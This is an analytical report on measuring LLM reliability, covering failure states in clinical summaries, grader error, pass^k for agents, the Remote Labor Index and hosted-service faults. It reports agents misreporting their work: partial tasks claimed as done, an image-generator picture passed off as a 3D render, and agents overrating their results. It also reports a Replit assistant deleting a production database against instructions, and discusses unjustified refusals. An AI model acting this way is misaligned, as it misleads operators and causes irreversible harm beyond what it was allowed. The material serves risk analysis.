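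In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated operational profile. For example, if a model has completed 95 of 100 tasks and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, it has a 56% chance of completing all of the next ten. Their method assumes that failure has already been defined, but they describe what counts as a failure as an open research question.

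Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model across all its possible applications, so engineers should assess each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Once a hospital has chosen a model, a set of instructions and a type of document, it can write a specification for that combination.

A language model's instructions are part of the component, so its failure rate needs to be measured again whenever they change. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 medical consultations under 18 different set-ups. The research team develops a product that writes such notes. Across one series of changes to the instructions, serious omissions fell from 61 to 0. In another comparison,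 adding a step that first extracted facts from the transcript raised serious hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) from 4 to 25. Because only 25 notes were tested per set-up, the one with no serious omissions could still produce them in up to 11% of notes.

### Seven states

A reviewer can classify an answer by whether its form is usable, whether it answers the question or declines to, and whether its content is correct and complete. The table lists seven proposed states for a component that summarises patient notes. Several examples come from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors checked summaries of 100 emergency visits.

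| State | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | Everything the use requires, and no errors | All relevant findings and the right plan |
| Correct but incomplete | No errors, but something required is missing | No mention of a heart murmur |
| Partly wrong | An error that the use does not depend on, or that the answer marks as uncertain | "Former smoker" for a patient who never smoked |
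| Unusable format | The next program or reader cannot process the answer | A record without its required fields |
| Justified abstention | No answer, because the source does not support one | "Not mentioned" when nobody discussed allergies |
| Unjustified refusal | No answer, although the source supports one | "Not mentioned" when the patient named an allergy |
| Confidently wrong | An error that the use depends on, without a warning | A likely stroke reported for a patient with a migraine |

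A summary can fit more than one failure state. Of the 100 GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues tested, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% a relevant omission. These figures add up to 99%, but only 67% of the summaries had any error, so at least 16 had more than one kind. A risk model must assign each answer to exactly one state. The simplest rule is to assign the most harmful state that applies and record the others in case the answer's use changes.

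Some answers are hard to classify. A clarifying question is a justified abstention if the request was ambiguous, but otherwise it is closer to an unjustified refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", partly because it ignores the size of an error. The seven states reduce this problem but don't remove it, since "partly wrong" still covers anything from a misspelt name to a wrong date.

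The most common errors may be the hardest to notice. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) attributes most failures to subtle distortions and over-interpretations rather than outright inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one summary changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". Although only one word is wrong, the answer belongs in the last row of the table because the severity can determine the treatment.

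An unusable format is much easier to catch because software can check the structure of an answer and request another. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* recommends checking the format before clinicians review the content.

### One omission in two uses

One of the summaries that Williams and colleagues examined left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye. The reviewing doctor scored this omission 4 out of 7, for potential permanent harm.

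Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's eye complaint but leaves out a measurement showing very high eye pressure. If a clerk uses the summary only to book the patient into the right clinic, the omission is a partial failure, because the summary still names the complaint and the clerk can do the job. If an eye specialist relies on the same summary to decide how soon to see the patient, the omission is a complete failure, because very high pressure can destroy sight within days. If the model started leaving out such measurements regularly, it would be in a degraded state for the booking service and a failed state for the clinic.

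Asgari and colleagues define a major error by its consequences, as one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrects it. By this definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, but omissions were much more common and so accounted for more major errors (286 compared with 84). These counts are for consultation notes written for clinicians, and the same sentences could be labelled differently in a letter to the patient.

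An answer that would be sufficient for a doctor can fail when a patient has to interpret it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants helped by a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources.

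Reported rates also depend on the unit of demand. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, who counted sentences. Their notes had about 29 sentences each, so if hallucinations were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in a similar share of summaries, 42%. At the same rate per sentence, doubling the length of the notes would raise the share to well over half. Asking for longer summaries to avoid omissions can therefore move answers from "correct but incomplete" to "partly wrong" or worse.

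### Pass marks and graders

Many evaluations use a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. Someone has to choose a pass mark to turn the scores into states. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated the completeness of notes from 1 to 5, giving 150 ratings to a language model's notes and 150 to doctors' notes.

| Lowest passing rating | Model fails | Doctors fail | Ratio |
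|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 28.7% | 22.7% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 74.7% | 54.7% | 1.4 |

The average ratings, 3.9 and 4.2, are close, but the ratings differ greatly at the bottom of the scale. As with accuracy bands, the threshold for failure should depend on how the answer will be used. For the GPT-4 emergency summaries, the failure rate is 67% if any error makes a summary a failure, but at most 3% if only errors with potential for permanent harm do.

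Graders may also disagree about the same answer. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in a medical record that a summary should probably have included. A language model grades each sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it, and the tool averages the grades. The researchers used *Learn then Test* to set the tool's thresholds so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's true omissions would go unflagged.

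Two clinicians then labelled the omissions themselves. On short visit notes, the tool failed to flag 6.7% of the omissions one clinician labelled and 21.0% of those the other labelled, so it met the limit only with the first clinician's labels. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 documents, but the clinicians also disagreed about which omissions mattered. Their agreement score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on short visit notes and 0.85 on longer hospital notes. The model that supplied the reference labels scored 0.66 and 0.80 against them. A risk analyst could calculate the risk separately with each clinician's labels, since an average would hide the disagreement.

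Agreement between repeated grades by one model is weaker evidence, because the model can make the same mistake each time. The tool's five grades were unanimous for 63% to 90% of sentences. Bedi and colleagues also warn that the grading and reference models may share errors because they belong to the same family. When they simulated shared errors for hallucinations, the proportion of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% on one dataset, above the 15% limit.

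Even a fairly good grader can distort the rate of a rare failure. Suppose it detects 80% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065

Suppose a grader flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and records 6.5% of all answers as failures. An analyst who knows these error rates can estimate the true failure rate as (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.02, which means about three quarters of the recorded failures are good answers. But with 1,000 graded answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0% to 4%, even if the grader's error rates are known exactly.

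### When an all-or-nothing score jumps

Suppose a summary has to include ten facts, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the summary passes only if all ten are right.

| Facts right | Summaries that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the second column might think the model had suddenly learned to summarise. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the "emergent abilities" researchers had reported in larger models were effects of this kind. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, but acknowledged that some jumps could be real.

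Later work supports that qualification. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks. This continuous measure still began to improve abruptly once the training loss (how badly a model predicts text) fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

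*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not advise against discontinuous measures. An all-or-nothing score is appropriate for a drug list that a pharmacist will follow without checking. But with such a score, a small drop in accuracy can also produce a sharp rise in failures. If an update lowers accuracy per fact from 99% to 95%, the share of failed summaries rises from 10% to 40%. Monitoring both figures would show whether a sharp rise in failures came from a small drop in accuracy per fact.

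The two ways of scoring can also conflict on the same results. On the three datasets with long documents, Bedi and colleagues' tool left an average of 7% to 10% of omissions unflagged, which meets the 15% limit. Yet 56% to 94% of those documents had at least one unflagged omission.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Because a language model usually samples its words at random, each prompt i has its own failure probability pᵢ. If p is the average over all prompts, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result has two parts:

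p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The variance in whether an answer fails comes partly from sampling within each prompt and partly from some prompts being harder than others. Suppose 90% of prompts fail with probability 0.02 and 10% with probability 0.5. The overall failure probability is 0.068, and the variance is 0.063, of which 0.043 is within prompts and 0.021 between them.

Five answers to each of 200 prompts measure the failure rate less precisely than one answer to each of 1,000 different prompts. The standard error is 0.012 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, so an analyst who treats the repeated answers as independent will underestimate the error. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a method by Miller, from a report by the AI company Anthropic, that widens the error margin for related questions. The same correction suits repeated answers.

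Differences in prompt difficulty also make a second attempt less effective. If a checker rejects every failed answer and asks again, the second answer fails 37% of the time, compared with 6.8% for first answers, because most failures come from hard prompts. Both attempts fail on 2.5% of requests, more than five times the 0.5% expected if they failed independently. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result for redundant programs, applied to two answers instead of two programs.

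Differently worded answers can be in the same state. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all confidently wrong. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. Disagreement between samples can help detect errors, but not when a model repeats the same wrong answer.

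Developers can largely remove the sampling by having the model always choose the most probable word, as Williams and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues both did. This makes tests easier to repeat, but a prompt that used to fail half the time may now fail every time, and repeating it would no longer help.

### Guessing, confidence and abstention

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives at most partial credit. They argue that this scoring encourages developers to train models that guess.

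Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 65 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 72 right. Under the usual scoring, the second wins by 72 to 65. With a target of 0.75, each error costs three points (the paper prints two), and the first wins by 50 to −12.

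Testers can use several targets to check whether a model's confidence is meaningful. With a target of 0.9, at least 90% of the model's answers should be right when it answers instead of abstaining. Each target also adds a point to the model's risk-coverage curve. The method tests the decision to answer, so it works even if the model never states a probability.

Tests from 2025 found serious weaknesses in language models' ability to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and additional reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models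 fail to abstain when it is not. If so, part of the problem is how models use that information when they answer, and training might correct this.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested training that rewards models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifts answers between "confidently wrong" and the two kinds of abstention, so a new version of a model can have a very different mix of states. The 2025 results therefore should not be used as failure rates for late-2026 models.

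A test also has to separate justified abstentions from unjustified refusals, because the overall abstention rate includes both. If a model declines 60 of 100 unanswerable requests and 45 of 900 answerable ones, its overall abstention rate is 10.5%, but 43% of those abstentions are unjustified.

### From failure modes to basic events

A review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found that only one of 30 studies of medical summarisation analysed risks to patients. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) have since adapted a standard engineering method, Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis, to summaries written by language models. A panel of eight experts listed the failure modes, and the method assesses each one by its frequency, severity and ease of detection. Engineers usually rate these on scales, so an analyst would still have to convert the frequency rating into a probability before using it in a fault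 tree.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts 15 failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its input and context, or in the surrounding system. These modes are causes, not states of an answer. Either lost context or faulty reasoning can produce a confidently wrong summary, so both belong below that state in a fault tree, joined by an OR gate.

Researchers use language models to write fault trees more often than they include them in fault trees as components. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) concludes from such work that where an error occurs can matter as much as its type, which is also true of summaries. "Omission" alone is therefore too vague for a basic event. "The summary sent to the eye clinic leaves out a dangerously high pressure reading" states both what the fault is and when it occurs, as Stamatelatos and colleagues require.

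The omission can cause harm only if the specialist also fails to notice it, so the two events belong under an AND gate. Bedi and colleagues' study of 75 reviews gives a rough estimate of how often clinicians miss omissions. Clinicians working alone found 50.4% of the important omissions. With the tool's flags, either the clinician or the tool identified 79.0%. If 10% of summaries had a serious omission, and clinicians missed these as often as other important ones, about 5.0% of summaries would have an unnoticed serious omission without the tool and 2.1% with it.

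Both figures are probably too low for routine care. The clinicians in the study had instructions to look for missing content and spent about 11 minutes on each review, which a busy specialist may not do. The two events may also share a cause, since both the model and the reader can easily overlook a brief remark in a very long record.

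## Failure states of language-model agents and services

A language model works as an agent when software lets it take repeated actions, such as searching files or changing records, until it finishes a task or stops without finishing it. An agent can complete only part of a task, or complete all of it but cause damage in the process, so its failure states need to differ from those for a single answer. Many agents run on a model that another company hosts, and a fault in that service can make every step less reliable without producing an error message.

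### Six states for a task

Suppose a company asks an agent to copy 40 customer records to a new database, check the copies and delete the originals.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Completed | The new database contains all 40 records, and the originals are gone |
| Completed with defects | All 40 records are there, but some dates are in the wrong format |
| Partly completed and reported as such | The agent copies 31 records and lists the nine it could not copy |
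| Partly completed but reported as done | The agent copies 31 records and reports 40 |
| Abandoned | The agent reaches its spending limit and stops without a usable result |
| Completed with harmful side effects | The agent copies all 40 records but also deletes another team's data |

An attempt that causes serious harm belongs in the last state even if the agent never finishes the task.

False reports need a separate failure state because a success rate does not reveal them. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. The first correctly reports the other 20 as unfinished, but the second reports eight of its 20 unfinished tasks as done. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the second agent's operator knows about only 12 of the 20 tasks that still need work. Of the second agent's 88 reports of completion, eight (9%) are false. This proportion is the selective risk of its reports, and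 a fault tree should include it wherever the next step relies on them.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a misleading result from an architecture project. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. The center also found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent that checks each result against the client's brief.

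Irreversible actions need a separate state because retrying does not undo them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Suppose an agent completes a task in 80% of independent attempts and deletes something important in 1% of them. Allowing up to three attempts raises the probability of completion from 80% to 99.2%, but also raises the expected number of deletions per task from 0.010 to 0.012. A model with only "success" and "failure" states would show the higher completion rate but not the extra deletions.

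### Steps, tasks and sessions

If an agent gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.99, independently, and never corrects an error, it completes the whole task 82% of the time. Recovery changes this considerably. With an error probability e per step and a probability r of correcting each error, the agent completes n steps with probability

[1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

Correcting half of all errors raises the result from 82% to 90%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 98%. The agent can correct an error only if it notices the error while it is still reversible. If the agent copies only 31 of 40 records and then deletes the originals, a later check will find the mistake but can't recover the nine missing records.

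Inferring a per-step success rate from a task's success rate is risky because steps may not fail independently. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 bank customer-service tasks that need 9.5 tool calls on average. The best agent completed 25.5% of them on one attempt, which would mean a success rate of about 87% per call if calls failed independently. Even when agents had all the necessary documents, the best one completed only 39.7%. Many failures must therefore have come from misapplying the bank's rules, and one such misunderstanding can spoil several calls.

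The effect of task length also varies. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that the rate of full completion fell almost to zero on the longest computer workflows, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects did not fall as the jobs took professionals longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long coding jobs in minutes. An analyst therefore cannot apply a failure rate per hour of human work from one kind of task to another.

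The whole task is usually the best unit for measuring completion. Steps are better for counting irreversible actions, because one task may contain no deletions and another fifty. A session, in which the agent carries information from one task to the next, is the right unit when an early error can affect everything that follows. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after users reported increasingly erratic behaviour in long ones.

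### Success on all k attempts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts the same task. In its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, one language model plays a customer and another acts as a service agent that has access to a database and a written policy. The agent passes if the final database matches the one correct result and its replies contain the required information.

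If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimated probability of success on all k attempts is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The measure, pass^k, is the average of this estimate over the tasks. For a task with six successes in eight runs and k = 4, the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average.

The result depends on how failures are spread over the tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the others. Its average is 80%, and its probability of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task is

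0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁸ = 0.51

If every task had a success rate of 80%, the probability that eight independent attempts at a task would all succeed would be only 0.8⁸, or 17%. As with Eckhardt and Lee's redundant programs, the same average can occur with very different probabilities of joint success or failure.

If an operator picks one task at random and has the agent do it eight times, such as producing the same report every night, the probability that all eight attempts succeed is 51%. For eight different tasks picked at random, it is 17%. A risk analyst therefore needs to know how repetitive the work is before choosing between these figures.

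Published results show the same concentration of failures. The GPT-4o figures come from Yao and colleagues, and the two later pairs come from *τ-knowledge* by Sierra, the company that develops the tests.

| Agent and tasks | One attempt | All attempts | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61% | About 25% (k = 8) | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
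| GPT-5.5, banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2.0% |

Agents have improved quickly on these tests. Sierra says leading models now routinely exceed 80% on one attempt at the older tasks, including telephone support tasks in which the customer has to take some of the actions. By December 2026, the best score on the banking tasks was 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

Some recorded failures were caused by errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. An agent that correctly handles a task with a wrong answer key is marked as failing every time, which looks like a consistent weakness. A test can also wrongly pass an agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after processing a return without the customer's confirmation, although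 this breaks the policy. Checking only the final database would therefore classify some unauthorised actions as "completed".

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. They calculated 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from these tests.

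The models' overall reliability score improved only slightly over the two years, although their accuracy rose steadily. Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their average success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, so their confidence would be a poor filter for false reports of completion.

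These scores are not failure probabilities. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

The score equals 1 when an agent always succeeds and also when it always fails. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the others scores 0.52, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. With five runs per task, the score is also too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

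The robustness score is easier to use in a risk model because it is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them. If an agent normally completes 80% of tasks and its score for tool failures is 0.95, it completes 76% when tools fail. An analyst could assign that figure to an "overloaded" state if tools fail in that state about as often as they did in the test.

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to check the record of each task for violations, such as wrong refunds or skipped identity checks. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore count the same as high-severity ones in 1%. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare, severe harm. For the same reason, a risk model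 should keep a separate count for each severity.

Severe violations were rare in the newest models, but 26 tasks are too few to measure how rare. If an agent committed none in any of the tasks, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Counting all 130 runs as independent would lower this limit to 2.3%. Rabanser and colleagues think their measures could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. That is plausible if the agent often ignored such instructions, but not if it did so once in 1,000 tasks.

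They do not offer a conventional failure rate because it requires a definition of failure, an operational profile and a set of operating conditions, and they argue that all three are unclear for agents in general. A company can define much of this for one job, as a hospital can for one kind of summary. For example, an agent that only changes delivery addresses has a short list of tools, a countable set of requests and a result that software can check.

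### What the Remote Labor Index counts as a failure

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, from product design to data analysis. Each has a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Three people compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

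In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, 17.9% for Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each rate measures a model together with its tools, budget and supporting software. For the mid-2026 tests, for example, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and usually $50 to $150 per project.

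Under the pass mark, very different failures all count as zero. One agent delivered a video that was useless to the client because it ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Another built a working web game with amateurish graphics, which a designer might be able to fix.

As with all-or-nothing scores for summaries, a modest improvement in quality can cause a large jump in the pass rate. If the quality of an agent's work followed a normal distribution with a constant spread, raising the pass rate from 2.5% to 17.9% would require quality to improve by 1.04 standard deviations. Raising it from 17.9% to 41.3% would require only 0.70, despite the larger gain in percentage points, because more of the work was already just below the pass mark.

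Mazeika and colleagues provide two further measures that help. In direct comparisons, evaluators choose which of two agents came closer to satisfying the brief. They also sorted the defects in about 400 evaluations from 2025:

| Defect | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The categories also do not show whether the agent reported that its work was incomplete, which an analyst needs to know to separate honest partial results from false reports.

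Scoring partial progress directly has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many tasks an agent completed. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer workflows, with about 27 checkpoints each according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had a partial score of 89.3% on a subset of tasks from a later version. If all checkpoints carry equal weight, that score could mean that it completed 89.3% of workflows and failed every checkpoint in the rest, or that it missed about three checkpoints in every workflow and completed none.

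The evaluators in the original Remote Labor Index study agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of agreement on borderline work because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of wrong passes by rechecking every success, and they expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

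Automated grading did worse. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge to match human pass rates for earlier agents, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge passed was unacceptable. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers compare versions, but its pass rate would be unsafe to use in a risk model. An analyst also could not rely on correcting for the judge's known error rates, because those rates changed with the model it was judging.

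### When the hosted service degrades

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in 2025 that made some of its Claude models' answers worse.

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| The system sometimes gave unsuitable words a high probability | 25 August | 2 September | Not published |
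| A compiler error could remove the most probable word | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month, about three weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic began rolling out the routing fix 30 days after the fault began, and the fix reached all of its own platforms by 16 September. None of these faults involved a new version of the model, so a rule that failure rates expire with each new version would not have detected them.

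The share of requests affected by a fault understates how many people it affects. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more severely, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and each session has 50 requests. If the errors are independent, a third of sessions contain at least one, but these are scattered single errors. If every request in a session goes to the same server, only 0.8% of sessions are affected, but they are in a degraded state because every request in them goes to a wrong server.

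Exposure to misrouting also varied by cloud provider. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A failure rate measured on one provider may therefore not apply to the same model on another.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem would also have been hard to detect when few requests were misrouted. Suppose a model normally fails on 5% of requests, but on 35% of those sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 5.24%. Testers would need about 72,000 graded answers for a 90% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 16% are misrouted, they would need about 240, or about 14 if they tested the affected servers separately. Anthropic has said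 it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should help if the tests cover each group of servers.

Some model changes are announced. When safeguards in Fable 5.2 flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, but customers who connect their own software must set up this fallback themselves. The same request can therefore lead to a weaker answer in one product and a refusal in another. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in one test. The model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. A risk analyst would therefore treat both models and the rule that switches between them as a single component.

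Truncated context can be harder to notice. Every model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the surrounding software may drop the oldest messages. If a dropped message contained the instruction to check the copies before deleting the originals, the agent may continue without following it. The operator can monitor truncation by logging each time it happens.

Overload usually causes delays or rejected requests. Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, so overload of its models should be visible, but an agent can still respond to it harmfully. If a refund goes through but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. If each refund has a unique number that retries reuse, the payment system can ignore the duplicate.

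### Which failure rates are usable

| State or condition | Usable rate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of a narrow, repeated task | Yes | Testers can check many results for one model, set of tools and mix of requests |
| Unfinished work reported as done | Only from the operator's own checks | The benchmarks score results without comparing them with the agent's report |
| Minor side effects | Roughly | The count depends on a language model's judgement |
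| Severe, irreversible actions | Upper limit only | Tests are too small to measure rare events |
| Overload and outages | Yes | The operator's logs record them |
| Announced switch to another model | Yes, if the service marks each switch | The operator can count switches and test both models |
| Silent fault in the service | No | Providers have published few cases, often without the share of requests affected |

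For actions with severe consequences, limiting what the agent can do is more dependable than estimating how often it fails. If the company with 40 customer records keeps the originals for a month, a wrong deletion takes some time to fix but loses no data.

An analyst can at least calculate a scenario for silent faults by multiplying the number of faults a year by their duration in years and by the share of requests affected. One fault a year that lasts 30 days and affects 0.8% of requests during that time would affect 0.07% of the year's requests. If it affected 16% of requests instead, the yearly figure would be 1.3%. The number of faults is the least certain input, because a single episode in one year is compatible with a rate anywhere from one every 40 years to almost six a year. Duration is easier to influence, because an operator who regularly tests the service with a fixed set of tasks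 may notice a large fault within days.
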